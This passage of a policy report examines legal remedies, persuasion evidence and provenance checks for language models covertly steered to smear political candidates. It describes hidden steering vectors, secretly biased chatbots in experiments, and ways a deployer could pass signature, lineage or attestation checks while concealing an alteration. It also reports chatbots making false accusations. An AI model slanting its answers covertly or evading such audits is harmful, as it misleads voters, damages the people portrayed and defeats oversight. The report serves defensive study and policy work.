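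The site hosting the checkpoint stores billions of numbers, none of them a readable statement about the person portrayed. Volokh notes in *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* (The Volokh Conspiracy) that bookshops and newsstands are liable if they know, or have reason to know, that something they sell is defamatory. Property owners can also be liable for defamatory notices they know other people have put up on their property. These are the nearest traditional rules for a file host. But American courts have generally read Section 230 as protecting online hosts even after a complaint, and that rule fits a checkpoint uploaded by someone else fairly well.

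Repeating a defamatory statement is ordinarily a new publication, so the resident who posted the answer could be liable too. The law firm Haynes Boone gives the example of a reporter who copies an AI answer about a football player into an article without checking it. The answer is about another player of the same name, and the article's subject sues the reporter, the newspaper and the AI company. In *Defamation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Tenzer also says that claimants may still succeed, partly because people republish false AI output.

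American law could nevertheless protect the resident more than the reporter. Section 230 covers users as well as websites, and in Barrett v. Rosenthal (2006) California's supreme court applied it to a woman who had reposted someone else's article online. If a court decides that the firm or the consultant created the answer, the resident can argue that she only passed on their information. She would lose that argument if she had supplied the accusation in her question or added details of her own. The reporter cannot make the same argument about an article he wrote in his own words.

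### Flattery, omission and damaging truths

The same consultant could help his employer by making the model praise the rival. If it falsely credited the rival with rescuing a bankrupt hospital, the claim might badly mislead voters, but it would harm nobody's reputation. The rival would have no complaint, Hallwin could not sue over a statement that is not about her, and voters could not sue for defamation on their own behalf.

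Suppressing Hallwin's achievements would usually fall outside defamation law as well, because leaving out facts is not making a false statement. So would opening every answer with a parking fine she really paid. The main exception is an arrangement of true facts that implies something false. "Hallwin became treasurer in March, and by June the school fund was empty" might imply theft even if both facts are true, and some American courts allow claims based on such implications. Harsh opinions are mostly safe unless they suggest undisclosed facts.

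The experiments suggest that steering shifts a model's tone and disposition more reliably than it inserts chosen facts. Defamation law covers those shifts poorly, because a colder tone gives Hallwin no factual statement to disprove. She has a much stronger claim when the model fabricates something specific.

### Europe: orders, data accuracy and serious harm

German courts have ruled faster, partly because a claimant who wants only an order to stop need not prove fault. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim order against xAI. Grok had falsely posted on X that Campact, a German campaigning organisation, gets its money from taxpayers, and the court treated the claim as xAI's own.

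The Munich Regional Court issued a similar preliminary ruling against Google in 2026. UTS (2026) reports that AI Overviews falsely linked two local publishers to fraud when people searched for either publisher with the word "scam". The Overviews had confused them with other companies. Search engines usually have some protection because they send readers to pages they do not control, but the court held that the Overviews did more than list links. ASIS International reports that Google had not corrected the claims after the publishers sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

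A German plaintiff in Hallwin's position could ask for a court order against the firm without proving, or even knowing, that anyone had steered the model. This would be quicker than an American lawsuit, but the order would bind only the firm, and the consultant might remain unidentified.

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) offers a different claim from defamation. It requires organisations that process personal data to keep it accurate and to take reasonable steps to correct or erase errors. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data-protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had falsely said that he murdered two of his sons, alongside true details such as his home town and the number of his children. Noyb asked the authority to fine OpenAI and to make it delete the output and adjust its model.

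An accuracy complaint does not require proof of actual malice or damage to reputation. In principle, it also covers false praise, though the person praised is unlikely to complain. Its weakness is that it requires someone who is responsible for the processing. That would probably be the firm for answers about Hallwin, and the consultant for his own use of her data. It is less clear whether a checkpoint itself contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, concluded in December 2024 that this has to be judged model by model.

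In England and Wales, Hallwin would not have to prove actual malice, and the defendants would have to prove that the statement was true. But the Defamation Act 2013 requires her to show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to her reputation. Tedone (2026), a London lawyer, thinks a claimant like Walters would struggle to show this if the statement's only reader did not believe it. Different users may also get different answers, which makes the audience hard to establish. The forum post could therefore be more useful to Hallwin than the original answer.

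Tedone considers it unresolved who, if anyone, publishes an AI-generated statement under English law. She also expects the argument based on warnings to weaken as people come to trust AI and stop checking its answers. If so, a steered model could do more damage under the name of a trusted service, but a court would also be more willing to treat its answers as statements of fact.

### Notice after the weights have spread

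Volokh proposes a rule based on notice. A company rarely knows when it designs a model that the model will defame a particular person, but it does know once that person writes in with evidence. It could then add the false claim to a list and use a filter to check each answer against that list before the user sees it, without changing the model. If it ignored the complaint and the claim kept appearing, the company would be acting with knowledge or recklessness. Volokh thinks a company that took reasonable steps to block the claim should not be liable for knowing falsehood, even if the filter sometimes failed.

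He compares a company that ignores such a complaint to a reporter who is told by the subject of a story that an accusation is false and publishes it without checking. In a 1989 case, a newspaper's staff had declined to listen to tapes that might have cleared the claimant, and the Supreme Court held that this "purposeful avoidance of the truth" could amount to actual malice.

There are serious objections to this proposal, and Volokh raises several of them himself. The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* acknowledges that allowing such claims will produce many more of them, including bad ones. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory*, perhaps the strongest argument for immunity is that AI answers are a valuable first step in research, which users can then check. People could also send notices to suppress true stories. Volokh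 partly answers this by arguing that a company should not have to investigate when the subject disputes an accusation made by a credible source. It is much easier to decide to block a claim about a conviction that appears in no source.

Filters are also imprecise and may block harmless mentions of Hallwin while missing the same lie reworded. James Keene's case against Google illustrates the difficulty. Keene, a former FBI operative, says that in May 2025 an AI Overview described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. He complained to Google several times, and by his account it apologised for an unknown error. His amended complaint of 14 October 2026 alleges that an Overview still described him as serving a life sentence that June, and that others called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" in July and a "former drug-dealing kingpin" in September. The September ruling that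 let part of his case proceed treated him as a limited public figure, so he must prove actual malice, and he relies on his earlier complaints to Google to do so. Google had not answered the new allegations when Bot Mutiny reported on them, and no court has decided whether they are true.

A steered model would make the same problem worse. Even after the firm blocked the embezzlement story, the consultant's edit would leave the chatbot prone to hostile guesses, so the next resident might read about bribery instead. Volokh sees no need to change the model for an ordinary hallucination, but the useful remedy for Hallwin is to replace the altered checkpoint with the original, so her notice should ask the firm to compare the two. Identifying the steering in the notice would also make it much harder for the firm to claim ignorance of the next false accusation.

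The proposal assumes that a company runs the model and can put a filter in front of it. An open-weight developer has no such filter on other people's computers. It could publish a corrected release, but nobody has to install it, and in this case the original release was not the problem. The hosting site could delete the consultant's file, but not the copies people had already downloaded.

Settlements also don't change the copies of a model that other people hold. Starbuck sued Meta in Delaware in April 2025 over a chatbot's claim that he had joined the Capitol riot, and Fortune reported that he wanted more than $5 million. They settled that August, and he went on to advise Meta on AI bias. Meta can change its own chatbot, but not other people's copies of its Llama models.

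Notice could still help Hallwin by stopping the firm's chatbot, getting the forum post removed and leaving the firm with little excuse if the accusations continued. If the firm keeps records of conversations, it could send a correction to everyone who received the false answer. But Hallwin would need to notify every other deployer she could find, and the consultant could meanwhile upload the same checkpoint under a new name.

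## What altered portrayals could do in an election

A defamation ruling would probably come too late to save Petra Hallwin's council seat. The smear would make her lose the seat only if a biased chatbot can change opinions, voters use the altered model, and enough of them change their votes. Experiments support the first condition well, but the evidence for the other two is much weaker.

### Experiments with biased chatbots

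In all the experiments below, the researchers made chatbots biased or persuasive with instructions or extra training rather than steering, so the results are about how people respond to a slant, whatever produced it.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) came close to imitating a secretly altered model. They had 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, chat with GPT-3.5. Without telling the participants, they added hidden text to each message that made the model liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants discussed two obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage. In the other, they played a mayor dividing money among four public services.

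On topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats who used the conservative model moved more towards the conservative side than those who used the neutral one. Their odds of moving at least a given distance in that direction were about 2.7 times as high (e^0.98, where 0.98 is the regression coefficient). On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative model multiplied those odds by about four for both parties. The liberal model had no measurable extra effect on those topics, because the neutral model had already moved people the same way.

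The budgets shifted too. Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5 points. Republicans who talked to the liberal model cut public safety's share by 6.6 points. Participants who noticed the bias seemed no less affected by it, although Fisher and colleagues could not randomise who noticed. They studied opinions of policies rather than people, and measured them only right after the chat.

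In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations moved people by 2 to 3 points on average on a 100-point scale of candidate preference, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. People who opposed the model's candidate moved most. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Trump supporters shifted almost four points towards Harris, while Harris supporters shifted just over two towards Trump. In experiments with about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles, the average shift was about ten points.

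The share of people who said they would vote for Harris also rose, by 2.1 points after a pro-Harris conversation, and the share for Trump rose by 1.4 points after a pro-Trump one. In Canada, the gains were 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre.

Two results suggest that a smear that works mainly through tone would have less effect. Conversations about a candidate's policies were more persuasive than those about personality. When Lin and colleagues told the model to avoid facts and evidence, Poilievre's gain fell from 7.2 points to 2.5. In the experiments covered earlier, steering changed tone more reliably than it inserted chosen facts, so it is better suited to persuasion through tone, the weaker kind. An invented prison sentence might do more damage than either kind, but Lin and colleagues did not test that.

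In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), published in *Science* that December, Hackenburg and colleagues studied what makes a model persuasive. They ran more than 91,000 conversations on 707 political issues, using 19 models that ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o and Grok-3. As Vargiu and Nai summarise the results, a tenfold increase in a model's computing power added about 1.6 points of persuasion, while training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 50 per cent more effective. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by an estimated 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who had disagreed, but it was also less accurate. Anyone with an open model's weights can train it this way, which is another reason to doubt that steering would be a manipulator's best tool.

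Later work has also found large effects in arranged conversations. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) had four commercial models argue with people about either the minimum wage or college fees for illegal immigrants. On the immigration question, some participants instead watched a short video of a human advocate. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models tended to be more persuasive than those from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

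But participants in such studies are paid to talk about politics, and those in the candidate experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Someone reading a slanted answer from an assistant they trust might be less guarded or pay less attention.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A field experiment from November 2026 tested persuasion in more ordinary use. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot with web search, image generation and a phone app, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly divided the participants into three groups for another eight weeks:

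- One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.
- A control group used the unmodified chatbot.
- A third group also used the unmodified chatbot, but ended with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. Velez and colleagues also treated one survey question as a vote on a $1,500 monthly payment. Covert persuasion moved that vote by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the open conversation. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the covert effect ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect could be zero.

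This is partly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered an argument about basic income. The researchers then added an economics story and suggested economic topics on everyone's home screen, and the share rose to 60 per cent by the end. Even for people who had at least one persuasive conversation, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

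A smear of Hallwin would not face quite the same obstacle, because it could appear when people asked the model about her. A smaller test within the same study is closer to that situation. In the third week, participants were paid to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented it either favourably or in a balanced way. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. That is about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign and half that of the open conversation. A slanted answer to a question someone has asked may therefore affect opinions more than weeks of hints. However, the test was about social media rather than a candidate, and the researchers had told people what to ask about.

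Participants in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them. They were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they had not used it noticeably less during the study. A company that steered a popular chatbot would therefore risk losing customers, a risk that does not apply to someone who anonymously modifies an open-weight model.

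### Who asked chatbots about the 2026 midterms

About half of American adults use chatbots, but few used them to follow the November 2026 elections. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8 per cent of the 5,273 adults the Pew Research Center surveyed in mid-October said they were using chatbots for this purpose, with 11 per cent of adults under 50 and 4 per cent of older adults saying so.

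*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) breaks down what that 8 per cent wanted:

| Purpose | Share of election users | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates' positions | 76% | 6.1% |
| Checking claims heard elsewhere | 71% | 5.7% |
| Candidates' lives and careers | 65% | 5.2% |
| Help choosing whom to vote for | 40% | 3.2% |

The last column multiplies each share by 8 per cent. Only 427 people in the survey were election users, so the middle column has a margin of error of nearly six points. Most of these users asked the kinds of question whose answers an altered portrayal would affect.

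The share of chatbot conversations about politics varies by service and date. In the last week of September, about 0.51 per cent of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and only 0.01 per cent asked whom or what to vote for, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). On Election Day, over 5 per cent were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Claude's users are only a small part of the electorate. In spring 2026, surveys by the research group Epoch AI found that 3 to 4 per cent of adults had used it in the past week. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes research that found between 5 and 18 per cent of queries were political in datasets of conversations with Grok and ChatGPT.

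People relied on chatbots more in contests they knew little about. Anthropic found that users were much more likely to want help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026) describes a Californian who faced 61 candidates for governor, uploaded the ballot to Claude and filled it out within half an hour. A voter in Baltimore spent an hour with Claude on a task that had previously taken about 20 hours. Someone saving that much time may not check the chatbot's answers for errors about a minor candidate, and there may be few news articles to check them against.

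The voters in these accounts used Claude and ChatGPT, which are closed services, so steering a downloaded model does not change the answers they get. To reach many voters, someone who altered a model would have to get it into a popular app, a newspaper's question-and-answer tool or a voting guide. The owner of a large chatbot already reaches many voters, but would risk its reputation by altering the chatbot's portrayals.

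Campaigns have found a way to influence closed services without altering a model. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that strategists were publishing more material online in formats that chatbots seem more likely to use, such as bullet points. This could make a candidate look better to every user of a service that searches the web, whereas an altered copy of a model on someone's own server could not reach those users.

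Chatbots also made enough ordinary errors that a deliberate one could go unnoticed. Just before the vote, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. One audit described by Bode and Groome found that answers about voter eligibility and when, where and how to vote were right about 92 to 95 per cent of the time. Answers in Spanish were right less often than those in English or Chinese.

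Usage figures also cannot show whether anyone altered a model during the campaign. Anthropic could count requests that broke its election rules because they passed through its own service. They made up about 0.002 per cent of American conversations in its September sample. Nobody has a similar count for open-weight models running on other people's computers.

### From exposure to votes

Suppose that a million people vote in Senator Tolvick's re-election, and that a chatbot smears her to everyone who asks it about her. If each person who turns against her votes for her rival instead, she loses one vote and the rival gains one, so her lead changes by two:

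change in lead = 2 × voters × share exposed × effect on each exposed voter

In the Pew survey, 5.2 per cent of adults used chatbots to learn about candidates' lives and careers. If voters do the same, that is 52,000 people. Assume that all of them ask about Tolvick. If the altered model has 2 per cent of the market, it reaches 1,040 of them, and if it is inside a service with half the market, it reaches 26,000. The table shows how many votes her lead would shrink by, using effects taken from the experiments:

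| Effect on each exposed voter | Little-used service | Service with half the market |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point (covert persuasion on basic income) | 21 | 520 |
| 2 points (pro-Harris conversation) | 42 | 1,040 |
| 7 points (pro-Poilievre conversation) | 146 | 3,640 |
| 21 points (open persuasion on basic income) | 437 | 10,920 |

A lead of one percentage point is 10,000 votes in this election. The popular service could overturn that lead only at the last of these strengths, and the little-used service could not overturn it at any of them. At 7 points, the popular service would change her lead by 0.36 percentage points, which would decide only a very close race.

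Most of the assumptions exaggerate the harm. Some people who ask about candidates will never ask about Tolvick, some have already made up their minds, and some who turn against her will stay home, which reduces her lead by one vote each instead of two. The effect may also fade before they vote. The conversations in the experiments were designed to persuade, while a modifier who wants to avoid notice would keep the slant mild. Other factors could make the harm larger than estimated. People may repeat what they read to friends, and chatbot use may grow. The 1-point row is also slightly too low here because it averages in people who never encountered the argument.

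Turning the formula round gives the share of voters that the altered model would have to reach:

share needed = lead / (2 × effect)

If the lead is one point and the effect is two points, that share is 1 / (2 × 2), or 25 per cent of all voters, about three times the share of adults who used any chatbot for election information in 2026.

Hallwin's race could be easier to swing. Suppose 10,000 people vote for her council seat and a fifth of them use the same local voting guide, which runs the altered model. A 7-point effect on those 2,000 people would move 140 votes from her to her opponent and shift the margin by 280 votes, or 2.8 percentage points. No survey has measured how many voters use such a guide in a council race, so the fifth is hypothetical. The example suggests that the risk is greatest where much of a small electorate uses one tool and has few other sources of information.

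### American deepfake laws and written answers

Bode and Groome note that the United States has no federal law on the use of AI in elections. More than two dozen states have passed laws on political deepfakes, but legislators wrote most of them with fake recordings and pictures in mind. A voting guide that states in plain text that Hallwin went to prison produces neither:

| State law | What it covers | A chatbot's written answer |
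|---|---|---|
| Texas (2019) | Video | Not covered |
| Minnesota (2023) | Recordings, images and representations derived from them | Very unlikely to be covered |
| California AB 2839 (2024) | Audio or visual media | Not covered |
| New York (2024) | Lists text, but the material must look or sound real | Doubtful |

New York's law comes closest, but a paragraph about Hallwin does not look or sound like a real event in the way a fake video does. The law's remedy is also a label saying that someone manipulated the material. Chatbot users already know that a machine wrote the answer, but they do not know that someone altered the model.

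In August 2025 John Mendez, a federal judge, struck down two of these laws, both from California. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Harris campaign advertisement, the satirical site The Babylon Bee and others had challenged them. Mendez held that AB 2655, which required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content, conflicted with Section 230. He also held that AB 2839, which let candidates and others sue people who distributed such content, violated the First Amendment.

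Kohls and a state legislator also challenged Minnesota's law, which makes some election deepfakes a crime. In January 2025 a federal judge declined to suspend it, because the legislator had waited too long to ask and the law did not cover Kohls's labelled parodies. The judge did not decide whether the law is constitutional. X filed its own challenge in April 2025.

### European rules

European rules cover text more readily. They might still miss a secret alteration on a small service.

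The European Union's AI Act treats a system as high-risk if its provider intends it to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. It exempts tools whose output voters never see, such as software for organising a campaign's volunteers. A voting guide altered to hurt Hallwin would count as high-risk, whether it used text or video, and its provider would have to manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight. But the Act defines a system's intended purpose largely by what the provider says in its instructions and advertising. Someone running a secret smear would describe the guide as neutral, so an authority would first have to uncover its real purpose. Amendments in 2026 postponed the duties for this category from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

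A separate rule in the Act has applied since August 2026. Anyone who uses AI to generate text and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. This would cover an automated news page about Hallwin. It is less clear whether a private answer to one user counts as published. As in New York, the disclosure would not mention the alteration.

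The regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025. Whether it covers a message depends on who is behind the message, not on the technology that produced it. It requires a label naming the sponsor and can cover text. If Hallwin's rival paid the guide's operator to slant its answers, the answers could count as unlabelled political advertising. An unpaid operator acting on personal conviction would have a better defence, because the regulation excludes opinions expressed in a personal capacity.

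The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce risks to elections. X is one of them, so the duty can cover Grok, the chatbot built into X. Hallwin's local guide would be far below the threshold. The duty therefore applies to services with enough reach to affect a national vote, but not to small ones that could matter in a council race.

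### The free-speech objection

Extending deepfake laws to text would let officials or judges decide, in the middle of a campaign, which written statements about candidates are false. American courts have been wary of giving the government that power. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to hold that statements lose First Amendment protection just because they are false. A federal appeals court struck down Ohio's ban on false campaign statements in 2016. Incumbents could also use a deepfake law that covered text against their critics, and a company afraid of penalties might make its chatbot refuse to discuss candidates, which would leave voters with less information.

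The usual alternative to a ban is counterspeech, in which Hallwin answers the accusation in public. This works poorly when the accusation appears only in private conversations, because she may never learn of it, and a public denial could spread it to people who had not heard it. Counterspeech would work better if researchers regularly tested popular voting guides and published the results, because she would then know what to answer.

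A narrower law could require deployers to disclose that they have altered how a model portrays particular candidates, without regulating whether the model's statements are true. The Supreme Court upheld disclosure rules for political advertising in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), while striking down limits on political spending. Under such a law, a party's chatbot could praise the party's candidate as long as it said it belonged to the party. But a disclosure rule compels speech, and it would need an exception for obvious satire. Covert operators would ignore the rule, so it would work only where someone could detect the alteration.

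Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, ruling on a lawsuit over a teenager's death, said she was not yet prepared to hold that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech. Steering could strengthen a deployer's claim to protection, because a deliberate slant against Hallwin, unlike a random error, expresses the deployer's view. But the deployer would have to admit to the steering to make that argument, and the admission could help Hallwin prove fault in a defamation case.

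## How provenance and duties on modifiers could help

A disclosure rule for altered portrayals works only if someone can check which model a chatbot runs and what its operator has changed. Provenance, a verifiable record of a model's origin and alterations, could supply some of the evidence for that check. The term covers four guarantees, and a company can satisfy three of them while steering every answer about a candidate.

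| Guarantee | Claim it supports | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | This file has not changed since its publisher signed it | Hash and digital signature |
| Lineage | This model derives from that one | Statistical comparison of answers or weights |
| Disclosure | The modifier made these changes | Model card or component inventory |
| Execution | This model and this code are producing the answers now | Hardware attestation or cryptographic proof |

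An invented company, Calder Civic, runs its voting guide on a genuine checkpoint that the model's developer has signed. Calder's server secretly adds a steering vector that makes answers about Senator Maren Tolvick colder.

### Integrity: hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, called a hash, which is often 256 bits long. Changing a single weight produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. A developer can publish the hash so that people can check their downloads, but an attacker who replaces the file on a website might replace the hash too. The developer therefore signs the hash with a private key. Only the holder of that key can produce the signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

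The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has built a free tool for signing models, which works with any size or format. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced it in April 2025 in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. OpenSSF points out that one team usually trains a model and another deploys it, so the file changes hands. In Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, a guide to signing with an online identity, the user enters both the signature and the signer identity they expect. HiddenLayer, a security company that helps lead the project, reports that Nvidia's model catalogue is adopting the standard.

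Users need to specify whose signature they expect when they verify a model. If EleutherAI had signed GPT-J, a user who required its signature would have rejected the PoisonGPT copy. A user who accepted any valid signature might not have, because the uploader could have signed under the misspelled name "EleuterAI". A signature shows who signed a file, not whether the model's output is accurate, so Petra Hallwin's consultant could sign his altered checkpoint and every copy of it would pass verification.

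Harmless changes, such as compressing a model or fine-tuning it to write better code, also give it a new hash that no longer matches the original. The file on Calder's disk is identical to the developer's, so its hash still matches. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, Sharif notes that model signing protects stored files but does not cover the answers a model produces.

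### Lineage: what a model derives from

When a hash does not match, an investigator may want to know which model the file came from. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. Uploaders can name a parent model, but the site does not verify the entry, and earlier research found that more than 60 per cent of models had no documented parent.

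Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test that needs only chat access. The tester sends random short prompts with no obvious continuation to the suspect model, the possible parent and several unrelated control models. They then count how often the suspect's first token matches each of the others'. If the suspect matches the possible parent on 600 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 450, the difference in standard errors is:

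z = (0.60 − 0.45) / √(2 × 0.525 × 0.475 / 1,000) = 6.7

For a single comparison, a value above about 1.6 would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. The limit gets stricter as the number of controls grows, and the suspect has to match the parent significantly more often than it matches any control.

When run on more than 600 models with 3,000 prompts each, the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 per cent of the parents it named were correct. Poor controls can make the test unreliable. With only four randomly chosen controls, its precision fell below 10 per cent on the more varied of two collections.

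*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for inherited mistakes, much as scholars trace manuscripts through shared copying errors. It uses 40 multiple-choice questions that the original model consistently gets wrong in a way an unrelated model rarely does. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, Stemma identified 87.8 per cent of related pairs, compared with 19.4 per cent for the test from Nikolić and colleagues. The comparison disadvantaged the older test, because answers to plain prompts were often compared with answers in chat format. When all the prompts were plain, the older test ranked pairs slightly better overall.

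An auditor who has a model's weights can compare them directly with those of possible parent models. The modelDNA tool does this in about two minutes by reading 100 to 300 megabytes of a file that may be 15 gigabytes. In one benchmark, it identified the correct parent for all 13 derived models and made no false matches in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. A tool with a true false-match rate of almost 3 per cent could still make none in 107 comparisons by luck.

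False matches matter because they lead to accusations. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight patterns in a Huawei model and an Alibaba model. Unrelated pairs usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied copying, and no neutral party could rerun the analysis. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed match, so their tool gives no verdict in doubtful cases. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that returns a set of possible ancestors, with a limit on how often the set will be wrong.

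Lineage tests could have helped after Gemma generated a false accusation against Senator Blackburn, by identifying applications built on the same weights. Knowing which model was derived from which can also help show whether a developer or a later modifier introduced a slant. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) infers this order from the text used in fine-tuning, which becomes more probable under the fine-tuned model and under models derived from it.

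Calder passes a lineage test because its model is the one it names. Stemma is meant to recognise a model however a company serves it, and it still detected 93.5 per cent of related pairs after changes to system prompts, document retrieval and sampling. Its designers did not test steering, but an edit that makes answers about one senator less warm would probably not change the answers to 40 exam questions. Neither chat-based test covers a modifier who tries to hide a model's ancestry.

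### Disclosure: model cards and inventories

A model card describes how a model was trained, what it is for and where it fails. A component inventory is a machine-readable list of the files in a system and their origins. Sharif notes that the two main inventory formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, record a model's lineage without verifying it cryptographically. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, proposes signing such records. A signature would reveal later tampering, but it cannot show that the record was complete when it was signed.

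*Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Crisostomi, Minut and Masi) shows that a shared steering vector can do something other than what its label describes, so vectors need provenance records too. A useful entry would include the vector's hash, the texts used to make it, the conditions under which the software applies it, and test results from before and after steering.

The developer's card for Calder's checkpoint is accurate. Calder can add a signed inventory that lists the checkpoint and leaves out the vector, and an outsider could not tell it from an honest one. But if a former employee later revealed the vector, the signed omission would be evidence that Calder meant to hide it. Disclosure also helps careful deployers, such as the firm that unknowingly used the consultant's model, because they can refuse files that come without a record.

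According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), European law has required providers to put machine-readable marks on generated content, including text, since 2 December 2026. Like the disclosure rule for published text, this requirement does not reveal whether anyone steered the model.

### Execution: what is running now

Calder's vector exists only in the running system, so catching it requires evidence about that system. Hardware attestation can provide such evidence in four steps:

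1. The server loads the model and its software into protected memory, which even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change, and the processor hashes what it loads.
2. The processor signs the hash with a key that its manufacturer built into the chip.
3. The user's device checks the signature and compares the hash with a published value.
4. If they match, the device encrypts the question so that only the protected software can read it.

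Calder fails at the third step if it has published the hash of ordinary serving software, because the steering code changes the hash. But it passes if it publishes the hash of the steered software instead, so outsiders also need the source code behind the published hash. Someone has to read that code and check that the software cannot fetch a steering vector after the processor has taken the hash.

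Apple has used a similar design since 2024 for the servers that handle some iPhone AI requests. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 chips, Zhu, Yin and colleagues found that protected mode slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7 per cent. But in October 2025, security researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which lets someone with physical access to a server extract its keys and forge attestations using equipment that costs under $1,000. This is a serious weakness here because the person steering the model may also have physical access to the server.

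A cryptographic proof can show which weights produced an answer without relying on a trusted chip. The deployer publishes a commitment, a kind of hash that fixes the weights without revealing them, and attaches a proof to each answer. *NanoZK* (2026) builds the proof one layer at a time and also commits to the activations that pass between layers. If steering changes one layer's output, the next layer's input no longer matches the commitment, and the check fails.

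Such proofs are slow. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) timed them for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed a system called zkLLM on a larger model, and *DiFR* (2025) collects earlier results. The hardware differed, so only the rough size of the numbers is comparable:

| Model | Proof covers | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
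| GPT-2 Small | 16 tokens | 104 seconds |
| GPT-2 Large | 16 tokens | 526 seconds |
| Llama 2 7B, with zkLLM | One inference | 388 seconds |
| Llama 2 7B, with a general-purpose compiler | One token | 2,646 seconds |

*DiFR* cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model one token at a time would take about 18 days.

Proving only a random sample would be more practical. Calder would commit to every answer when sending it, and an auditor would later choose which ones Calder had to prove. If 1 per cent of answers are about Tolvick, 300 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.95). If one proof can cover a finished answer and takes 388 seconds, the 300 proofs would take about 32 hours, which a large service could manage every month.

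*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a faster protocol that commits to a model's activations in 5.8 milliseconds and reveals only some of them for checking. Its guarantee is weaker and rests on an assumption about how well activations distinguish one computation from another, instead of on standard cryptography. A mild steering edit would be a demanding test of that assumption.

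### The European threshold for modifiers

Technical guarantees help more if someone is required to provide them. The EU's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose model to document it and summarise its training data, among other duties. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

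Its guidelines estimate training compute as six operations per parameter per token. Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

original training = 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

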